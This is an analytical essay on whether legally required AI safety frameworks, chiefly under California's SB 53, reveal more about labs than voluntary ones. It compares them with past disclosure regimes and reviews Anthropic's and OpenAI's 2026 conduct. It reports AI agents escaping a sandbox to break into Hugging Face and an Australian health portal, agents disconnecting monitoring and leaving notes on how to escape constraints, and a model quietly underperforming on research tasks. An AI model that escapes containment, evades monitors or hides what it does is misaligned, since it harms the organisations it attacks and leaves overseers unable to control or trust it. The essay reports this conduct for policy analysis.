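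It is now much less certain that the cards made food safer. Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%, and officials and commentators around the world cited this result when arguing for their own grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, tested it with 26 years of hospital data instead of five. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history a few years before the cards arrived, and admissions were falling as it ended. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

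Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But inspectors assign the hygiene scores, and the way they scored may also have changed. After the cards arrived, scores bunched at exactly 90, the lowest that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think the most plausible explanation is that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant would otherwise have narrowly missed an A. The best remaining evidence that kitchens became cleaner is that faults in the building itself, such as broken ventilation, fell by about 19%. An inspector would find these harder to ignore because the next inspector might notice them.

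The grades also became less useful as more restaurants earned an A. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 58% of the county's restaurants had an A when the programme began, and 83% had one by 2003. Diners could still use the cards to avoid the worst kitchens, but not to find an outstandingly clean one. If a rule gave labs a pass for meeting a minimum standard, the pass would likewise become less useful as more labs earned it.

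### Ways to look better without being better

A duty to publish facts gives firms a reason not to find them out. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work from 1985 and 1994 showing that firms may gather less information if they must disclose whatever they learn. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects.

A lab could reason in the same way about tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a test costs $1 million to run and is worth $2 million to the lab because it helps engineers improve the model. There is a 30% chance of an alarming result, which would cost the lab $10 million if it became public. A lab that can keep the result private gains $1 million by running the test. A lab that must publish would also lose an average of $3 million from the publicity, leaving it $2 million worse off, so it doesn't run the test. Everyone, including the lab, then knows less because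 of the duty to publish. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring labs to run the test as well as publish the result, but only if they know which test to require.

Firms may also put their effort into what the public can see. An American programme, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, collected many measures of how well nursing homes cared for their residents but published only some of them. In a study that Dranove and Jin review, Lu found that the published measures barely improved after the programme began, while the unpublished ones got worse. Nursing homes had not increased their spending on staff or other things that improve care, so they seem to have shifted effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones.

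Hospitals can also choose easier patients. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but the adjustment was imperfect, which encouraged hospitals to turn away the sickest. An AI lab likewise has a good deal of freedom to choose which version of a model it tests and how hard it tries to draw out dangerous abilities.

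Compulsory disclosure has worked better where the measure was close to what people cared about. From the late 1990s, Massachusetts water companies had to report the contaminants in their water, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every customer. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that the larger companies reduced their violations of drinking-water rules by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Embarrassment or the prospect of angry calls to regulators may have been enough, since most households cannot switch suppliers and the companies probably did not fear losing customers. That is encouraging for AI, because most of the people a lab's model might harm are not its customers and cannot take their business elsewhere either.

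### Firms that never wanted to join

In 2005 the European Union made companies listed on its stock exchanges prepare their group accounts under international accounting standards. Some German companies had already switched by choice, and others had waited until they had to. Christensen and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of accounts improved among the companies that had switched by choice, but not among those that had waited. The standards left a lot to each company's judgement, so a company could follow them without becoming more open if it did not want to.

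Daske and colleagues (2013) found a similar split across many countries. They separated "serious" adopters, for whom the new standards were part of a wider effort to be open, from "label" adopters, who changed little except the name of the standards they used. Shares became easier to trade and the cost of raising money fell only for the serious adopters. The same division appeared among companies that had switched voluntarily, so even then investors had to look at how each company reported rather than rely on the fact that it had switched.

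India's Companies Act of 2013 requires large or profitable companies to spend at least 2% of their average profits on social causes, or explain why they have not. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018) found that companies that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, but some large companies that had been spending more reduced it.

Making a voluntary act compulsory can remove information about the companies that do it. Suppose four companies with equal profits spend 0%, 1%, 3% and 4% of those profits on social causes. If a law brings them all to 2%, the first two pay more, the last two pay less, and the total stays the same, but nobody can tell any more which companies are generous.

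A company that had been spending more than 2%, partly to be admired, may have cut back because spending earned less admiration once every large company had to spend something. An official minimum also gives a finance director a respectable reason to spend no more than the law requires. A company that spent money only because it cared about the cause would have had less reason to change, so staying above 2% was some evidence that a company cared.

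Cutting back on voluntary effort matters more in safety than in charity, because one careless firm can do so much harm. In the example of the ten labs, suppose the law lowers the indifferent labs' annual chance of an accident only from 5% to 4.5%, while the committed labs relax and their chance rises from 1% to 3%. The expected number of accidents then rises from 0.34 to 0.39 a year. A low minimum could therefore make things worse, but only if committed labs cut back a lot, which labs that fear catastrophe itself should not do.

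### What decided how much outsiders learned

The fields differ in what outsiders could learn from the voluntary act and from the compulsory one.

| Field | When firms could choose | When the law required it |
|---|---|---|
| British audits | who wanted an audit | reliable accounts from everyone, but not who wanted an audit |
| Salad dressing labels | the fat in low-fat dressings | the fat in every dressing |
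| Los Angeles hygiene cards | mostly the good grades | every restaurant's grade, with some generous marking |
| International accounting standards | partly who was serious | little about who was serious, without a close look at the accounts |
| Indian social spending | how much each company was willing to give | more from companies below 2%, less from some above it |

Making an act compulsory hid the most information when every firm could do it and the choice to do it was what had been informative, as with the audits. It hid the least when firms had to publish a measurement, because measurements differ between firms whether or not the firms chose to publish them. Someone also has to be able to check the figure. A laboratory can measure the fat in a bottle of dressing, and a county inspector can visit a kitchen, although the bunching at 90 suggests that inspectors' work needs checking too.

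A safety framework is mostly a declared policy, so it resembles the accounting standards more than the nutrition label. A law can require every lab to write one, but reluctant labs can comply on paper without changing what they do. California's model reports are more like the nutrition label because they contain test results, but the state has nobody to repeat the tests.

A law that sets a minimum lets firms do more than it requires, whereas one that prescribes exactly what every firm must do does not. The British companies that later kept their audits had already been paying extra for them when audits were compulsory. But firms also need a reason to exceed the minimum, such as lenders who notice the difference, since some companies treated the minimum in the Indian law as a target.

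*Coarse Grades*, a theoretical paper on certification, argues that when firms can choose whether to be tested, a simple pass or fail may inform the public better than exact scores. A firm that would barely pass benefits from getting the same grade as better firms, so more firms agree to be tested, and this can outweigh the loss of detail. When testing is compulsory, firms don't need that incentive, and exact scores are more informative. Lawmakers who require every lab to take part can therefore ask for figures, such as how often testers got past a model's filters and how long it took them, where a voluntary scheme might have been limited to a pass or fail grade.

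## What have labs revealed since the laws took effect?

California's SB 53 is the only American law of its kind with a record to examine, and by December 2026 that record covered eleven months. Most of what outsiders learned in that time concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company wrote a new document for regulators and kept its older policy.

### Anthropic's two policies

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, although it could have named its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework the law requires. The older policy would stay voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

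| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; loss of control | chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated AI research |
| Other contents | capability tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights, response to incidents | planned safeguards, advice to the industry, public goals, regular Risk Reports |
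| If Anthropic breaks it | the Attorney General can sue | no legal duty to follow it, but Anthropic may not mislead people about catastrophic risks |
| If Anthropic changes it | must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | needs its board's approval |

Anthropic's legally binding compliance framework covers some dangers that its voluntary policy leaves out, notably cyberattacks. The voluntary policy commits Anthropic to explaining its decisions in much more depth, through the Risk Reports, but that commitment is not legally binding.

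A sincere lab has a good reason to write two documents: one that promises the state what the lab is sure it can deliver, and a voluntary policy with the harder goals its lawyers would cut from an enforceable document. But the promises outsiders most want to rely on are then likely to be in the voluntary policy, which nobody can enforce.

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", as models become more capable or competition grows. Two months later, it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. This is consistent with the announcement, because "these commitments" referred to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and test results, and Anthropic dropped the pause commitment openly. However, that commitment was the company's best-known promise, and a casual reader in December could easily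 have thought that the law now protected it.

The law protected the promises in the compliance framework while they remained in it, along with the publishing and honesty that SB 53 requires of every large lab. Anthropic could drop the pause commitment because that promise was only in the voluntary policy.

A lab can rewrite its framework before breaking it, so putting Anthropic's pause commitment in its compliance framework would have mattered only if a model had crossed the threshold while the commitment was still in force. Anthropic would then have had to pause, rewrite the commitment at once, or risk a lawsuit.

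### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the European Code of Practice calls for. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond what the law requires.

Like the old document, the new one covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. For most of these dangers, it sorts models into three tiers. A model in the top tier for loss of control, for example, outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and could hide its actions from anyone monitoring it. OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to review the whole framework at least once a year.

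Its commitments are looser, though. The second and third tiers for biological weapons use almost the same definitions as the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, but the new document does not attach specific safeguards to each. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it does not say what that level is. The new document omits the explicit promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. It also omits the escape clause about competitors, though OpenAI has little need for one when it decides for itself what risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", and it has no tiers yet for manipulation.

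Labs that wanted to be more precise could have copied METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template for meeting the European Code and SB 53. METR suggests running lighter tests every time a model's effective compute doubles, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them. METR would give outside evaluators versions of a model with minimal safeguards, so that they could see its full capabilities, while OpenAI says it "may solicit" outside input. One draft of the template also sets a numerical cyberattack threshold, which a model crosses if it can solve half the time challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR did not believe that even this template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. But METR could be exact more easily than a lab could, because it had no models to release and no lawsuit to fear.

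OpenAI and METR define cyberattacks and weapons risks in nearly the same words, probably because both drew on the European Code. Regulation therefore seems to be giving labs a common vocabulary. This makes their documents easier to compare, but readers can no longer learn much about a lab from a well-chosen definition.

OpenAI's document fits the prediction that labs would promise less once they had to keep their promises. But one document is weak evidence of a trend, and the company kept its firmer text in the Preparedness Framework. To learn how the law changed the industry's promises, researchers would have to score the legally required frameworks of Google, Meta, xAI and the other labs on the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025, and compare each with the lab's earlier policy. The 2025 scores predate the law, so they don't measure its effect.

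### A dispute over "in conjunction with"

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated its cyberattack risk High, the first of its models to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework by releasing the model without these safeguards.

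OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the text. It said a model needs these safeguards only if its cyber abilities occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement.

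The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome is publicly known.

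This ambiguity can make a promise look stronger than it is. The indifferent lab described earlier would lose 20 by keeping its promise and gain 3 if outsiders believed it. Suppose there is an even chance that its next model will be High for cyberattacks, but only a one in ten chance that the model will both be High and count as autonomous. Outsiders who read the promise broadly think the lab expects to lose 10, so they take its signature as a sign of sincerity. The lab reads the promise narrowly and expects to lose only 2, so it signs.

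Labs made ambiguous promises before the law too, but they had less reason to explain them. Once a broken promise could lead to a fine, OpenAI had to say publicly what its framework meant and how it had applied it. Outsiders learned that the safeguards depended on two conditions, one of which OpenAI could not measure well. They can now hold the company to that reading. If a later model is rated High for cyberattacks and can clearly work alone for days, OpenAI cannot easily say that the safeguards are unnecessary.

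The dispute also exposed a way around the duty to explain changes. A lab has to justify amending its framework, but it can instead interpret a promise more narrowly in a report on one model and say that it has changed nothing. SB 53 makes this defence more attractive because its ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

A court could make the defence less attractive. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, and if they treated safety frameworks the same way, labs would have a reason to write clearly. Nobody with authority has yet decided which reading is correct.

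### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint, in September 2026, is easier to check. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project searched OpenAI's reports on models released since May for the risk tiers in the company's new legal framework. It found none in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times that year.

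OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test two months earlier, so readers most wanted to see the tier that was missing.

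The framework's text partly supports each side. OpenAI wrote that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details" of its assessments. Neither phrase clearly promises a published tier for every model. But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk, and that it documents the results in the public report that SB 53 requires for each new model. By law, that report must summarise the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model escaping its control. So even if OpenAI's wording doesn't require it to publish tiers, it may still have to explain what it concluded about loss of control.

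This complaint, too, has no publicly known outcome, but it shows one way the law is useful. Because OpenAI had to publish a framework, an outside group could compare the four categories listed there with the reports and find a gap, without needing access to the company or a view about its motives. In February, by contrast, the critics could not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, because that required a test that OpenAI itself did not have.

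The two complaints also concerned different documents. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the legally binding text, and in its reported reply OpenAI disputed what the text meant, not whether it was binding. Three months later OpenAI named a separate, looser document as its framework under SB 53. The February dispute may have encouraged the change, but the European Union was also about to start enforcing its own rules, which may have contributed.

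### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the usual filters against cyberattacks switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an environment with almost no connection to the outside. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they found a flaw in the one service that linked the sandbox to public software libraries, and worked their way to a machine with internet access. OpenAI says the models reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. The models broke into its systems to look for those answers.

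Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. California later alleged that about 700 agents had taken part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

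OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53, though it is hard to think of an incident closer to what safety frameworks are about. Nobody was hurt, so the attack did not count as a reportable loss of control. The law also has a rule on models that deceive their developers, but it exempts tests designed to provoke deception. KQED takes this exemption to cover OpenAI's test, which is debatable because the test was meant to measure hacking, not to tempt the models into escaping. But the state also said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

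Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but that there was more to do. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom should have signed his original bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it.

The duty to follow a published framework may not have helped much either. In May, OpenAI had written that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a sealed environment with limited ways out. In July the models did run in such an environment, but it failed to contain them. A lab can therefore follow its framework and still fail to prevent the harm, unless the framework also promises that the safeguard will meet some standard. OpenAI's risk assessments under the same framework mostly cover models already released to outsiders and include only some internal uses, and one of the models in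 the July test was unreleased.

Other incidents came to light in the following months. In June, OpenAI's agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not reach individual medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Australian officials learned of the breach almost three months later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then told the public, and OpenAI apologised for its slow response.

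### What the attorneys general did

The first formal response came from states without a law like SB 53. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen others, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They told the company to preserve its records and protect staff who reported wrongdoing, and warned that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Citing press reports, they listed warning signs from before the attack: in earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected, and one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints.

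The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it showed that it could run one safely. The request is understandable, but OpenAI uses such tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks. Without them, both the company and the public would know less about what its models can do, so a sandbox that works would be a better remedy than pausing the tests.

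California opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The Attorney General's department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it kept such tests under strict control, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more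 than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI has rejected the state's account. A spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab had found. OpenAI pointed out that it had published a technical report and strengthened its safeguards. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company had also commissioned and published an independent report and notified the affected organisations. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

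The state chose older laws for this case. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and does not mention SB 53. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage that describes the suit's purpose as enforcing consumer protection laws and ending a public nuisance. SB 53 could still come up, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and a breach of another statute can count as one.

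The older laws also offer stronger remedies. The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to hand over any profits from the alleged violations. For a large lab, either order could cost far more than $1 million, SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. The older laws' penalty is smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match that fine.

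According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI told the state during this investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Outsiders who relied on the company's disclosures would have missed about two thirds of them. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but the state says OpenAI has refused to give details.

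OpenAI is right that there is no comparison with other labs. When the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier labs that had disclosed models escaping from containment, and KQED points out that the others may have kept quiet. Anthropic's case was milder because a researcher had challenged its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, though the model then went further than asked. Without a duty to report such events, outsiders can't tell a lab with no escapes from one that hides them. The lawsuit may make other labs less willing to disclose escapes, because they have seen an admission to investigators become a headline. OpenAI, however, had little choice about disclosing the July attack, since the victim had already found it.

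### How outsiders found out

So far, requiring frameworks by law has destroyed little information about the labs, because most leading labs already had one and having one revealed little. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept their older policies public. Anthropic did withdraw its most informative promise in 2026, but that promise was in a voluntary document, and Anthropic withdrew it for reasons Karnofsky had been giving since before SB 53 passed.

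Outsiders certainly knew more about OpenAI in December than they had in January. Only a small part of that knowledge came from SB 53.

| What outsiders learned in 2026 | How it became public | Did SB 53 help? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI then took responsibility | no |
| OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian health portal | Australia's prime minister announced it | no |
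| OpenAI had lost control of agents over 80 times in tests | California's Attorney General investigated | no sign that it did |
| OpenAI requires certain cyber safeguards only for autonomous models | OpenAI explained its rule and defended it against a complaint | yes, by raising the stakes |
| OpenAI had not published risk tiers for its newest models | the Midas Project compared its reports with its framework | yes, by requiring both documents |

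The frameworks themselves seem to have neither gained nor lost yet from being required by law. The law has produced texts that outsiders can check and has led OpenAI to give explanations it might not otherwise have given. But the facts that best showed how OpenAI ran its tests came from a victim, a foreign government and an investigation under older laws.

This conclusion rests mainly on evidence from one company in an unusual year. Unlike with the chemical plants, there is no group of similar labs outside the law to compare with, and OpenAI might have explained itself to critics in February without the threat of a fine. Labs also send confidential reports to the state under SB 53, so the law may have produced information that only officials have seen.

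## What can still tell labs apart once frameworks are compulsory?

Once every large lab has to publish a framework, outsiders learn nothing about a lab's intentions from the fact that it has one. But labs still make many other choices for themselves, such as when to hold a model back, which customers to refuse and which new rules to lobby for. Outsiders can judge these choices as they would judge a promise, mainly by asking what the lab gave up and whether a lab that did not care about safety would have done the same.

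### Holding back a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

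Labs normally sell their best model, so Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding its own from general sale, but it is hard to tell how much. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic thus lost about two months of general sales. Sales to partners could offset some of that loss, because Anthropic planned to charge them two and a half times Fable 5's later price once their free credits ran out. The credits probably cost Anthropic much less to supply than their face value.

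Anthropic may have lost even less. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, describes sceptics who wondered whether the company simply lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. If so, it gave up no sales by turning customers away. Anthropic says it acted purely for safety.

The restriction also brought Anthropic a lot of attention. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused the company of using fear to market the model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for the cynics, since Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public and then sold a version with guardrails two months later. That release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for its share offering. If the publicity is worth more to a lab than two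 months of sales, the lab gains by holding the model back, whether or not it cares about hackers.

The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview, although a sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of the institute's simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

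The research group Epoch AI then collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations reported far more serious flaws than usual after they got access, but they were also spending far more on the search. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

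These results make it unlikely that Anthropic was bluffing about the danger, but they don't show why it held the model back. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's task was never to judge the company's motives. Even a lab indifferent to safety might hold back a model this dangerous to avoid being blamed for an attack.

The motive for a restriction on Fable 5 is even harder to read. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model at first performed worse on some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic could say the restriction slowed a dangerous kind of progress, but it also hindered anyone trying to build a competing model. After developers protested, the company changed the model so that it tells users when it refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model.

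The Mythos restriction is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the company's compliance framework is, because Anthropic probably gave up some money by imposing it. It is weaker evidence than restraint that brings no publicity, such as the delayed releases at OpenAI that became public only in court.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic suffered more visible consequences from its dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department threatened to drop the company, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production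 Act to force it to remove the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label, which bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, according to The Washington Times (2026), but it objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do. Hegseth wrote that troops would not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

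The courts have disagreed about who was right. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation two to one. The majority accepted the department's fear that Claude could be unreliable in military use, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Amodei had written in February that, as far as the company knew, its two exclusions had not held back the military's use of Claude.

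The dissenting judge did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

As a signal, the refusal has an advantage over the Mythos restriction because the department had spelled out the penalties beforehand, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking. It is harder to say how much the refusal cost. Anthropic said in its March complaint that hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk in the near term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. By September it was claiming billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).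 Anthropic had a reason to make its losses sound large when it was suing over them. It had the opposite reason when it was reassuring customers, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

The refusal also won Anthropic customers. Within days, Claude passed ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic may have expected some public sympathy, but there were much safer ways to get more downloads than provoking the government into blacklisting it.

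OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic lost its contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, so OpenAI did not have to choose between those limits and a contract. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic was willing to lose a contract over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they cannot conclude that OpenAI cared less about either.

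The refusal also does not show how Anthropic would act if its own models became too dangerous to develop further. It had dropped its pause commitment on 24 February, two days before it refused the Pentagon. CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signaling" and warns that the signals can contradict each other. Here they can be reconciled, since the Pentagon could take away some of Anthropic's customers, whereas a long pause would have threatened its place among the leading labs. Outsiders should not assume that because Anthropic was willing to risk heavy losses for a narrow principle, it would risk much greater losses for a broad one.

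### Asking for stricter laws

A lab gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while it was still a bill, and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other labs already followed. It also wrote that without the bill, competition would push labs to cut back on safety and disclosure (Anthropic, 2025). A sincere lab would want its rivals to face the same rules, but so would a lab that only wanted to avoid a disadvantage. Anthropic also preferred SB 53 to the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, whose "prescriptive technical mandates" might have demanded more of it.

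The endorsement is somewhat more informative because Anthropic gave it while it could still influence the governor's decision, and because Anthropic asked for more than the bill contained. Its requests included more detail about labs' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules.

OpenAI's position changed more. It opposed the 2024 bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to make the law stricter by requiring labs to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their security throughout development.

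Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could create a "moat" around established labs, because newer companies would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made a similar point to Newsom a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer rules. The argument is weak for now when applied to small companies, because SB 53 requires frameworks only from large labs.

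The argument that a monitoring requirement would favor OpenAI is stronger when applied to its large rivals. OpenAI had already started to pay for monitoring of this kind. If the law required it of everyone, OpenAI would pay little more, while a large rival without such monitoring would have to pay the full cost. A lab in OpenAI's position would therefore have asked for the requirement whether it sincerely cared about safety or was indifferent to it.

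OpenAI also risked little by asking, because the legislative session was almost over and the request might well come to nothing. It had not said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. It defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. California later alleged that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests. If OpenAI had asked for a duty to publish every such loss of control, the rule would probably have hurt it more than most of its rivals, and its motives would have been easier to believe.

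The proposal may still be a good one. Kimura himself says that the rules might both protect OpenAI from competition and be necessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked the company's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. If legislators can judge whether a rule would work, they do not need to know why a lab supports it.

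### Inviting outsiders to check

A lab can also let outsiders examine its work. This comes close to meeting Spence's condition, because a lab with more to hide should expect worse findings. Suppose a review takes staff time worth 1, and a published report of serious faults would do a lab damage worth 10. A careful lab puts the chance of such a report at 5%, and a careless lab puts it at 50%. If being believed is worth 3, the careful lab invites the reviewers because it expects to lose only 1.5, while the careless lab doesn't because it expects to lose 6.

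If labs can block publication of a review, both labs risk only the 1 unit of staff time, so both invite reviewers. A published review would still show that the lab could tolerate the findings, but outsiders would not know how many other reviews it had suppressed. Requiring labs to announce each review before it began would let outsiders find out.

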